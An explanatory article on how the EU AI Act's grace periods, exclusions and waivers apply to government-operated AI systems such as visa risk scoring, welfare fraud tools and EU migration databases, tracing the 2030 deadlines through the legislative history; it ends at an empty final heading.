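# Government-operated AI systems and the risk of long oversight exemptions

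## How AI law applies to the state

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) bind governments as well as companies, but many give the state's own systems later deadlines or exempt some of them entirely. The main European example is the EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Public authorities already use software to sort visa applications, select benefit claims for investigation and search fingerprint databases. Whether the later deadlines cause harm depends largely on what older laws, such as data-protection law, can prevent in the meantime.

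In 2023, the journalism collective Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been giving short-stay visa applicants a risk score since 2015, using variables like nationality, gender and age. By 2023 the ministry had profiled millions of people. Applicants with a high score went automatically to an "intensive track", which could mean extensive investigation and delay. The ministry's data protection officer, whose job is to check that it uses data lawfully, warned of possible ethnic discrimination, but the ministry kept using the scores.

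The Dutch data-protection authority may already inspect that system under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. In May 2023 it summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). Under the AI Act, an inspector could ask for more, including test results and technical documentation that the ministry would have to prepare in advance. But those duties start only on 2 December 2027, and they may not apply to a system that a public authority already uses until August 2030.

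### What sets the state apart

The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider, which supplies a system it has developed or commissioned, and a deployer, which uses it. A public authority can be both. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government website that lists such systems, the ministry describes the visa tool as internally developed, so the ministry is responsible for the tool's design as well as its use.

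A visa applicant cannot withhold data or go elsewhere, as a company's customer usually can, because the form is compulsory and only the state issues visas. EU legislators took account of this in the criteria for adding uses to the AI Act's list of sensitive ones. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to weigh how far people depend on an outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out of it, and how much power the deployer has over them through its status or authority.

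The state also writes the rules that bind it and funds the bodies that enforce them, and the penalties reflect this. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent fines apply to its own public authorities. EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million for the same offence, and the money goes into the Union's general budget, which also funds the institutions.

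A ministry must have a legal basis for what it does, give people reasons for its decisions, and answer to courts and a parliament, so it is not simply freer than a company. For AI in policing and migration, member states must also choose an inspector that meets the independence conditions of data-protection law.

### High-risk systems

The Act's detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, and Annex III lists those most relevant to public bodies. It includes tools that evaluate whether someone is eligible for public benefits, or that help to reduce or reclaim them. It also includes several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. In migration, it covers lie detectors, tools that assess the security or irregular-migration risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

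A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk after all, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. For other systems, the provider makes the judgement itself, documents it and registers the system, so an authority that builds its own tools also classifies them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the duty to include a short summary of the grounds in the register, but inspectors can still ask for the full assessment.

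### Four ways in which oversight can be missing

A grace period temporarily exempts systems already in use when a law starts to apply. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, operators of a high-risk system in service before the starting date must comply only once they significantly change its design. The outright bans apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030. In *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, Köver and Biselli (2026) reported on German plans to use AI to process asylum decisions, visa applications and residence permits, and on experts who warned of a free pass for the authorities. If Germany puts such a tool into service before 2 December 2027, the grace period will cover it. The same amendment postponed the starting date from August 2026, which gave authorities sixteen more months to put systems into service under the grace period.

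An exclusion has no end date, so an intelligence service that uses an AI system exclusively for national security stays outside the Act however often it redesigns the system.

A waiver is a decision that lets one agency or system depart from a requirement, usually for stated reasons. Normally a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements, before anyone uses it. Under Article 46 in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the inspecting authority may allow a specific system to be used before the assessment is finished for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases the police may start using the system before they request permission. If the authority then refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. The waiver is fairly tight because it lasts for a limited period, the authority may grant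 it only if it concludes that the system meets the substantive requirements, and the Commission and other member states have 15 days to object.

The last gap arises when a rule applies but nobody enforces it. The Dutch visa system ran under the GDPR for five years before the regulator summoned the minister, and by then journalists had published the story. The internal warning had changed nothing. The summons was not a finding that the system was illegal.

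Britain, which is outside the AI Act, offers a more recent case. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, describes two generative AI tools that the Home Office uses in every asylum decision. Officials do not tell claimants about the tools, and Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the case summaries that one of them produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. Claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary that the decision-maker reads. Neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms. The register has exemptions, so this does not prove a breach, but it leaves outsiders with little information about the tools. The Open Rights Group also complains that officials routinely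 cite national security when they refuse information requests about immigration AI, which gives ordinary administrative tools some of the secrecy of systems excluded from the Act.

These gaps need different remedies. A grace period expires on its own and a waiver comes up for review, but ending an exclusion takes new legislation. If a rule already applies but nobody enforces it, setting a new deadline makes no difference.

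### What older law requires, and what AI rules add

The AI Act leaves data-protection law in force, so a grace period under the Act does not suspend the GDPR. A public body still needs a legal basis for processing personal data, must collect no more than it needs, and must assess the risks before starting any processing likely to endanger people's rights. People can ask to see their data and, with exceptions, have a right not to face significant decisions made by a machine alone. For years an authority could avoid that last rule by having an official sign off each case. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, when it held that a score can itself count as the decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it.

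National data-protection authorities enforce these rules against ministries and police forces. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) does the same for the EU's own institutions and agencies, and it also inspects their AI systems under the AI Act. It published a strategy for this new role in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. One agency it supervises is eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large border, visa, asylum and police databases. eu-LISA maintains the central systems, while national police, border guards and consulates enter and search the data under the supervision of their national authorities. A wrong record can therefore involve both the EDPS and a national authority.

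Equality law forbids discrimination, including rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. It has gaps for migrants, since the EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. But a general equality statute can in effect require public bodies to test their AI systems for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police had been using the software since 2017, and the ruling came only because one man sued.

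Administrative law also requires public authorities to stay within their legal powers, hear the person concerned and give reasons, and it usually provides an appeal. It works best against a formal decision. An applicant can appeal a visa refusal, but may have nothing to appeal if a risk score only delays the application, and may never learn of the score.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that existing law gives some protection, but not enough. The reason it gives is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, and so cannot tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone, such as an applicant for a public benefit. The Commission proposed the Act and has an interest in calling existing law insufficient. Still, comparing the duties supports its claim in one respect, timing.

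Under the text in Osborne Clarke, the provider must test a high-risk system before its first use, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and examine the training data for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets an inspector judge compliance. A public body that deploys the system must register its use and assess the effect on fundamental rights, covering who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how they can complain. It must send the results of this assessment to the inspecting authority. Once the system is running, the deployer must assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is being used on them. Anyone harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Inspectors get full access to the documentation and training data and,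 as a last resort, to the source code.

Older law can address many of the same faults, but often only after a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit, and investigators may then find that nobody tested the system or kept logs. The amended Act also lets equality bodies obtain AI documentation through the inspecting authority, but during a grace period there may be none to obtain.

Public bodies can check their AI tools for discrimination before the deadline. Data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which makes it hard to measure whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. Since the summer of 2026, the European Union has allowed deployers to process such data for bias testing where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. As an example of where bias can exclude people from services, the legislators cited eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public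 permits.

The new transparency does not extend to visa applicants, however, because systems used for policing, migration and border control are registered in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, providers do not have to describe the data a system uses or its operating logic, and deployers do not have to include a summary of their fundamental-rights assessment. The Dutch national register is more open, since anyone can read the ministry's account of its visa tool there.

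### Purpose limitation and function creep

Much of the state's AI uses data that people gave for another purpose. Data-protection law restricts such reuse through a rule called purpose limitation. Under the GDPR, however, a legislature may authorise a use incompatible with the original purpose if the law is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security. The rule therefore constrains agencies more than parliaments, whose main constraint is fundamental rights.

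Purpose expansion is a neutral term for adding new uses, users or groups of people to an existing system. Function creep is a critical term for purpose expansion that is gradual and contested. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change must be one of kind, so handling twice as many visa files with the same tool would not count. Function creep differs from innovation, according to Koops, because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative, and so have not had the discussion it needs.

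Kornweitz, in *function creep*, argues that such changes are part of how algorithmic systems normally operate, not a technical exception, because developers build these systems to serve many functions. This explains well why expansion is so common, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding which expansions to stop. Koops's definition is more useful for that decision because it focuses on whether anyone openly debated the change.

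A vote in a legislature is the most obvious form of open debate. In 2013 EU legislators gave police access to Eurodac, a fingerprint register built for asylum claims. Opponents could read the proposal, argue against it and later challenge it in court. They have less to challenge when staff gradually change how they use a system. Suppose consular staff start to treat a place on the "intensive track", which was meant to divide up work, as a reason to refuse the visa. The score now serves a different purpose, although the written rules and the software are the same. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because a legislature can also transform a database through a series of votes that each look minor.

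### Simple rules and machine learning

The Dutch visa tool does not use machine learning. Ministry staff analyse past applications and draw up profiles of large groups of applicants. The software compares each new application form with those profiles, on points such as the purpose of travel and the place of application, and reports a hit if they match. The ministry describes these in the Dutch Algorithm Register as predetermined, simple "if-then rules".

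Several well-known scandals involved equally simple methods. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over the year. The Dutch student-finance agency DUO selected students for fraud checks by their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents, and the government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. Both systems went wrong without using a learned model. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) explains indirect discrimination through the idea of a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postal code, that correlates with a characteristic like nationality or ethnicity.

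It is unclear whether the AI Act would cover such systems. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. But the 2026 amendment lists expert and knowledge-based systems as AI technologies. The visa tool is hard to classify because its rules are fixed, but staff derived them from historical data.

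So these cases are not evidence that an AI Act in force on time would have prevented the harm. But they show how public bodies behave when nobody makes them test a scoring rule, tell people about it or correct its errors, and those failures do not depend on the technique. If-then rules are about the easiest kind of software to inspect, and an outsider could have read these in an afternoon, yet oversight took years to catch the problems. It is unlikely to work faster on a model whose own developers cannot fully explain its results.

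## The EU AI Act's 2030 deadlines for public authorities and migration databases

Article 111 of the AI Act sets the grace periods for AI systems already in use. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply, and the EU has until 31 December 2030 for the AI inside its large migration and police databases. Private companies have no final deadline for their existing systems, which the Act covers only if someone significantly changes the design. In this respect, the Act is stricter with the state than with private companies.

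### The rules for existing systems

Under paragraph 1 of the article, AI components of the databases in Annex X must comply by 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists the laws that established each database. The databases are the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts; the Visa Information System; Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint register; the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings; ETIAS, a travel-permit system whose launch the EU has repeatedly postponed; and ECRIS-TCN, an index of non-EU nationals with criminal convictions. The annex also lists the laws on interoperability, the technical links between these databases.

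The 2030 deadline for migration databases applies to any AI component, high-risk or not. After 2030, the detailed requirements will still cover only components whose use is on the high-risk list. That list leaves out some common border tasks, such as verifying travel documents or confirming that a traveller's fingerprints match those in the passport.

Paragraph 2 applies the design-change rule to other existing high-risk systems, but those "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which a public hospital might use.

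The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the two 2030 deadlines as exceptional and justifies them by public accountability. The default was therefore to leave existing systems alone, and legislators made an exception to bring in the state's systems. Critics of the long deadlines sometimes miss this because the dates also look like a privilege compared with the rules for new systems.

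The 2030 deadline for public authorities covers systems intended for their use. A fraud-scoring tool that a company builds for welfare offices clearly qualifies. Recruitment software that a ministry buys off the shelf is a harder case, because its maker intended it for any employer. The ministry could argue that the deadline does not apply and that it may use the unchanged software indefinitely, as a company may. That reading fits poorly with the stated reason for the deadline, since a ministry is no less accountable for software it bought ready-made, but the Act does not define when a system is intended for public authorities.

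### One tool, four sets of dates

Suppose a company sells a tool that assigns people risk scores, and the same version enters service in three places on 1 March 2027. A bank uses it to judge loan applicants, a welfare agency uses it to assess eligibility for benefits, and an Annex X database uses it to flag travellers. In January 2028 the company releases a redesigned version, which a second welfare agency installs. All these uses are on the high-risk list.

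| Where the tool runs | In service from | Must comply | Time in use before the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 March 2027 | Only after a significant change in design | No limit |
| Welfare agency | 1 March 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or on an earlier significant change in design | Up to 3 years and 5 months |
| Annex X database | 1 March 2027 | By 31 December 2030 | Up to 3 years and 10 months |
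| Second welfare agency, new version | January 2028 | From the first day | None |

The bank may never have to comply with the AI Act. By autumn 2030, an inspector will be able to demand the test results and technical documentation for the agency's copy of the tool, but the Act will still not require the bank to produce either for its identical copy.

The longer the bank can go without changing the software much, the more it benefits from this. Lenders have commercial reasons to revise their scoring models as the economy changes, and a large enough revision would end the grace period. Public bodies may keep the same tool for longer. Without a final deadline, a system like the Dutch visa-scoring tool, in use since 2015, could stay outside the Act for as long as the ministry did not change its design much.

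The rule gives the first welfare agency a reason to postpone large changes to its tool, including those that would correct a known fault. If the agency significantly redesigns the tool in June 2028, it must comply then, more than two years before the final deadline. A small correction would not end the grace period, but correcting bias may require a larger change.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

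Under the original Act, the requirements for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026, and authorities with existing systems would have had four more years to comply. The European Union's amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 but kept the deadline of 2 August 2030, which leaves two years and eight months. For the Annex X databases, the time between the start of the requirements and the final deadline fell from almost four years and five months to just under three years and one month. In both cases, the extra time that existing government systems get over new systems fell by sixteen months.

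The grace periods ending in 2030 are still the longest fixed ones in Article 111. Companies whose generative AI systems were on the market before August 2026 had four months to start marking their output as artificial. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have two years, until August 2027, to make older models comply.

The interval is shorter only because the amendment gave new systems a later starting date. No existing public system has to comply sooner. A welfare tool in use since 2025 had to comply by 2 August 2030 before the amendment, and it still does. Some public systems now have much longer to comply. Under the original text, the welfare agency in the example would have had to comply from the day it introduced its tool in March 2027, but now it has until August 2030.

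artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints the old and new wording side by side, and a comparison turns up a less obvious change. Paragraph 2 used to contain a fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems. It now refers to the date on which the high-risk chapter starts to apply. If legislators postpone that chapter again, the cut-off will move with it and more systems will qualify for the grace period, without any further change to Article 111. The 2030 deadline would stay where it is unless legislators moved it separately.

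Paragraph 1 kept its fixed cut-off of 2 August 2027. That date was originally a year after the high-risk requirements were due to start, but it is now four months before they start. The legal position of a database component that enters service in October 2027 is therefore unclear, because it arrives too late to be covered by the December 2030 deadline but before the requirements begin.

Paragraph 2 excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that phrase means every AI component of an Annex X database, the October component gets no grace period and must comply as soon as the requirements start in December 2027. If it means only the components that meet the August cut-off, the October component falls under paragraph 2 and has until August 2030. The amending regulation does not address this ambiguity, which affects any component that enters service in the four months between the August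 cut-off and December 2027.

### Later copies of an existing system

EU product law normally applies to each item separately, so a manufacturer cannot keep selling an old design under old rules merely because it sold the first item in time. For high-risk AI, however, recital 39 in the amending regulation's preamble ties the grace period in paragraph 2 to a "type and model" of system. If one unit is lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model share its grace period as long as the design stays the same.

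Suppose a company installs a benefit-scoring tool in one town in November 2027 and sells unchanged copies to two hundred other towns in 2029. None of these towns has to comply until August 2030, even though the two hundred later buyers introduced the tool well after the requirements had started. The second welfare agency in the earlier example could likewise gain two years and seven months by choosing the old version instead of the new one in January 2028. If the later customers were banks, their copies might never have to comply.

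Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*, described the Commission's proposed clarification of the grace period as a "significant divergence". The clarification matters less for public authorities than for businesses, because every copy used by a public authority has the same final deadline of August 2030. But it affects which product an authority is likely to buy between 2027 and 2030, since the older model may be cheaper and come with less paperwork. The authority would then have to bring that model up to standard or replace it by the deadline.

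A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 111 does not mention types or models. Recital 39 does not explain how to apply those words to software. Two towns may buy the same fraud-scoring product and train it on their own residents' records, so that the two copies would give the same person different scores. A supplier would call them one model, but a regulator could reasonably treat them as two systems, particularly if the bias in each comes from the local data.

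Opponents could also invoke the word "lawfully". If the first town had no legal basis to process its residents' data, they could argue that the tool was never lawfully in service and that later customers therefore get no grace period. No court has decided whether the word should be read that broadly.

### What counts as a significant change

A system under paragraph 2 loses its grace period if it changes significantly. The 2024 preamble equates a significant change with the Act's term "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because a tool that entered service before the requirements applied may have had no conformity assessment, and therefore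 no record of the changes its provider planned.

It is also unclear whether a change in purpose ends the grace period. The 2024 preamble refers to changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 and recital 39 of the amending regulation mention only changes in design. Without changing the software, the welfare agency might go from using its score to decide which claims an official should read first to using it as a reason to stop payments. A strict reading of Article 111 would leave the grace period intact, while the 2024 preamble suggests that it should end.

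The broader reading suits public systems better, because an authority can increase the consequences of a score without changing the code. It is also less certain, because the binding text does not mention purpose and legislators did not add it when they rewrote the paragraph in 2026. Function creep therefore falls partly outside the trigger. Updates to the large AI models inside some government tools raise a similar problem, because a supplier may change the model while the agency's software stays the same.

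### Redesigned database components

Under paragraph 1, a design change does not trigger earlier compliance. If eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, substantially redesigns an existing component in 2028, the component still does not have to comply until 31 December 2030. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required compliance when new database legislation led to a significant change, but it set no final deadline.

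The Act is most generous to the state on this point. A bank or welfare agency that overhauls its scoring tool must comply at once, while a database holding millions of people's records can undergo the same overhaul and keep its grace period. If eu-LISA replaced an old component with an entirely new system after August 2027, the new system would probably miss the cut-off. But the Act does not define the difference between a redesign and a replacement, so an agency that wanted more time would have reason to call its work a redesign.

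In the meantime, paragraph 1 does oblige legislators to take the AI Act's requirements into account when they replace or amend the laws behind the databases. The same duty applies to the periodic evaluations that those laws require, which the Commission usually conducts. An evaluator should therefore consider, for instance, whether a component has adequate logs, human oversight and tests for bias.

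The duty is weak because it covers only the evaluation of a component. An evaluator could report that a risk-screening tool has no usable logs and recommend a correction by 2030, and eu-LISA could lawfully keep using the tool in the meantime. Legislators have even more freedom, since they can consider the requirements and then adopt different rules. But an evaluation may reveal before 2030 that a component exists and what it lacks, which the AI Act would not otherwise make known.

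### What applies before 2030

The Act's prohibitions, in Article 5, apply to both old and new systems, and most have applied since February 2025. Under them, authorities may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. The ban on social scoring could cover a welfare tool that penalised people for behaviour unrelated to their benefits or treated them disproportionately harshly.

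Ordinary risk scoring mostly falls outside these bans. A score for how likely a traveller is to overstay a visa does not predict a crime under Article 5 if overstaying is not a criminal offence. The ban on AI that infers emotions covers workplaces and schools but not border posts, so a border lie detector is a high-risk system and can benefit from a grace period. The bans stop some of the worst uses, but they do not require anyone to test or document tools that remain legal.

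Until the 2030 deadlines, data-protection law provides more of the oversight. Article 2(7) of the Act preserves the GDPR, the separate directive for police and criminal justice, and the regulation that binds EU institutions. Under the amended Act, an authority can later reuse parts of its data-protection risk assessment in its fundamental-rights assessment, so a welfare agency that does the first assessment carefully now will have less to do in 2030.

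The EDPS still supervises the databases' central systems. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, asked legislators to confirm the EDPS's role as AI inspector in a binding article, so that the Commission's AI Office could not claim the task. Legislators confirmed the division of work, but only in the preamble.

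Until December 2030 the EDPS can enforce the AI Act's prohibitions against existing database components, but not the high-risk requirements. It can still use data-protection law to inspect eu-LISA, order corrections or ban the processing of particular data, but it may have to work out for itself how an AI component performs.

### Registration and fines after the deadlines

Once a public authority's high-risk system must comply with the Act, the authority has to register its use of the system in an EU database. It may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered. For a welfare tool, most of the entry will be public, including the tool's purpose, the data it uses, broadly how it works, and summaries of the agency's assessments of the risks to fundamental rights and personal data.

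Policing and migration systems will go into the closed section of the database. In the worked example, a benefits claimant could look up the welfare agency's tool in the autumn of 2030, but a traveller could not look up the same tool inside an Annex X database in 2031. Inspectors will still be able to learn from the closed section that a system exists. The end of the grace period will change much less for journalists, researchers and the people these systems score.

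If an authority concludes that its own system is not high-risk, the 2030 deadline does not apply to it. The Commission had proposed to stop registering such systems, but legislators kept the registration requirement. The EDPB and EDPS had objected that providers would claim the exemption without much thought and that the savings would be small. The Commission estimated that at most 1,485 companies would each have saved €100 a year.

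The Act's rules on fines are also more lenient for public bodies. A company that breaches the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for an EU institution such as eu-LISA is €750,000. Member states may exempt their own authorities from fines altogether, as they may under the GDPR. Germany exempts most public authorities from GDPR fines, but the Dutch regulator fined the country's foreign ministry €565,000 in 2022 for poor security in its visa system.

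Exempting ministries from fines can be reasonable, because a fine on a ministry largely moves money within the public budget. But a country that does so still needs another effective way to enforce the Act. The amended text requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties and other measures, which can include warnings and non-monetary measures. Inspectors can also order a non-compliant system to be withdrawn. The threat of losing the tool that selects its cases could deter a welfare agency more than a fine, if inspectors are willing to use this power against another part of the state.

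### The dispute over a loophole

While legislators were still negotiating the amendment, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the grace period "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in the law (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). He argued that the later starting date gives companies a reason to release products early, especially the riskiest ones, because those face the most obligations.

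Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of hiring software that enters the market before 2 December 2027 and stays outside the Act indefinitely because nobody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems already on the market would never have to comply. The article gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities generally, but that date applies only to the Annex X databases.

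The legislators replied in recital 40 of the amending regulation that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities put the effective application of the rules at risk and threatened to raise costs significantly. In the preamble to the final draft of that regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they added that these delays had already made compliance more burdensome than expected.

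The European Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development. Providers can comply with the Act without these standards, but a system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as sufficient accuracy or adequate human oversight, and may get it wrong.

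This is a good reason to postpone the requirements for new systems, but a much weaker reason to exempt existing systems after the standards have arrived. A bank's unchanged scoring tool will be no harder to assess in 2032 than a new one. The 2024 preamble cites other reasons for the exemption, namely legal certainty, time to adapt and uninterrupted use of existing systems, but these support a transition period better than a permanent exemption.

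The EDPB and EDPS took a position between the two camps. They accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully within the Commission's control. But they warned that a later cut-off would let more systems qualify for the exemption for existing systems, and recalled that they had opposed that exemption as early as 2021. They suggested keeping the original date for some obligations, such as those on transparency. Legislators instead postponed the core high-risk obligations together. This was a missed opportunity, particularly for public systems, because a ministry can tell people that it is using AI on them without a European technical standard.

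The argument about missing authorities is also weaker for the Annex X databases than for most other systems. The 2024 Act had already named the EDPS as their inspector, and the EDPS had supervised personal data processing in several of them for years. The EDPS may need more staff and technical expertise, but the EU did not have to wait for member states to create it.

Lagodinsky's warning about early releases applies less to public authorities than to companies. A company that sells to banks can hope to avoid the requirements permanently, whereas a welfare agency that rushes a tool into use before December 2027 delays them by at most two years and eight months. Soares quotes people who expect a rush but gives no example of one. The larger risk for authorities may be an ordinary purchase in 2027 or 2028 of a tool whose supplier never kept proper records of its training data or tests. The tool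 could score claimants for three years before August 2030, when the agency would have to reconstruct those records, replace the tool or stop using it.

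## Why states give their own systems more time

The European Commission first proposed exempting AI components of the migration and police databases without the 2030 deadline, or any other. Its April 2021 proposal, in what was then Article 83, exempted every component that entered a database up to a year after the Act started to apply. A component would lose the exemption only if legislators replaced or amended the database's founding law in a way that significantly changed the component's design or purpose. The exemption covered the whole Act, so the bans on the most harmful uses would not have applied to these components either.

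### From exemption to deadline

Two months later, the EU's data-protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, objected in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They argued that existing systems should also have to comply fully "after a certain implementation phase". The draft already gave everyone two years to prepare, and they saw no reason to exempt the databases for longer. They also found it unclear what counted as a significant change, and noted that outside events can make an unchanged system more dangerous, for instance if attackers learn how to deceive it. They wanted such events, and well-founded complaints, to count as significant changes too. Digital and migrants' rights groups, including European Digital Rights, also campaigned against the exemption.

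National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, kept the Commission's wording. In the Council's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022), France, which chaired the talks, did not change Article 83 but moved the Act's general starting date from two years after entry into force to three. France wanted to give member states more time to prepare and companies more time to adapt, and it cited the GDPR as an example. But the GDPR had given only two years, and it then applied to data processing already under way. The later starting date would also have given authorities another year to install exempt database components, because the cut-off for the exemption depended on that date.

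The European Parliament (2023) proposed fixed deadlines instead. It adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's legislative record. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints the three institutions' wording side by side. Counted from the Act's actual entry into force in August 2024, their proposals would have had these effects:

| Text | Database components that get extra time | Their deadline | Deadline for public authorities' other existing high-risk systems |
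|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | In service before August 2027 | None | None |
| Council, 2022 | In service before August 2028 | None | None |
| Parliament, 2023 | In service before August 2024 | August 2028 | August 2026 |
| Final Act, 2024 | In service before August 2027 | December 2030 | August 2030 |

Although Parliament secured a deadline, the governments got most of the extra time, with more than two years beyond Parliament's date for the databases and four years for other public systems. Negotiators agreed on this behind closed doors in December 2023. The Act's preamble doesn't explain why they chose 2030, but the year looks like a compromise between Parliament's dates and the governments' preference for no deadline.

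The final Act also applied the bans to existing components, and it kept Parliament's requirement that legislators consider the Act whenever they amend the law that established a database. But like Parliament's version, it dropped the rule that a redesign could end a component's exemption. That omission matters more with a deadline at the end of 2030 than it would have with Parliament's deadline of 2028.

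### The practical reasons

Many of the high-risk requirements are written for providers that plan for them from the start. If an agency bought a fingerprint-matching component in 2015, the supplier may have kept no records of how it chose the training data, and the contract may give the agency no right to demand them. A redesign also needs money, and eu-LISA might have to wait until 2028 for it because the EU plans its spending in seven-year frameworks and the current one ends in 2027.

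These are good reasons to give old components several years to comply. They do not explain why the extra time also covers components that enter service as late as July 2027, almost three years after the Act entered into force. An agency that signs a contract in 2026 knows the requirements and can write them into the contract. Parliament's cut-off of August 2024 fitted these reasons much better.

Several of the databases are also meant to share a service that compares fingerprints and facial images. A change to that service requires new tests with each database and with the national systems that connect to them, which is a reason to give linked databases a common deadline. But a false match in the shared service can mislead visa officers as well as police, so early testing is more valuable, even if repairs take longer.

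Separate founding laws create a similar legal problem. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three regulations for the Schengen Information System alone. Such a law may fix what a component does and which data it may use, and eu-LISA cannot change that on its own. However, the AI Act has the same legal rank as these laws and can bind the databases directly, as the data-protection regulation for EU institutions does. Where a founding law conflicts with a requirement of the Act, legislators could suspend only that requirement until they have amended the law. Under the Commission's draft, a database would never have had to comply if legislators never revised its founding law.

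Missing technical standards cannot have been the original reason for treating the databases separately, because the Commission requested the standards two years after it drafted Article 83. Their absence is still a reason to postpone some requirements, such as those on accuracy. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and dismisses the 2026 postponement as a way for Brussels to gain time. If Raposo is right, legislators should change the requirements for everyone rather than give the state longer delays.

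Continuity of service is a more serious concern. If a fingerprint system failed the requirements on the first day and an inspector ordered its withdrawal, border guards and asylum offices might be unable to do their work. A welfare agency that lost its eligibility software might pay people late.

This is a strong argument against switching systems off abruptly but a weaker one for a blanket delay, because inspectors can order a correction before a withdrawal. Legislators could also let an agency apply for more time for a particular system if it gives its reasons, as the United States does with waivers for federal agencies. The agency would have to explain what would stop working and when it expected to comply, whereas Article 111 grants the extra time without requiring any explanation.

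The security argument for more time is that details of a screening tool could help people evade it. The drafts addressed this risk in a separate provision. Under the Council of the EU's 2022 text, police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems keep the technical documentation on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. This protection has no end date, so a delay adds little, except that even cleared inspectors have no documentation to read until the delay ends. The risk from outside attackers may also be a reason to test old systems sooner, since a component that nobody has tested against new forms of deception may be easy to fool.

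### The political explanations

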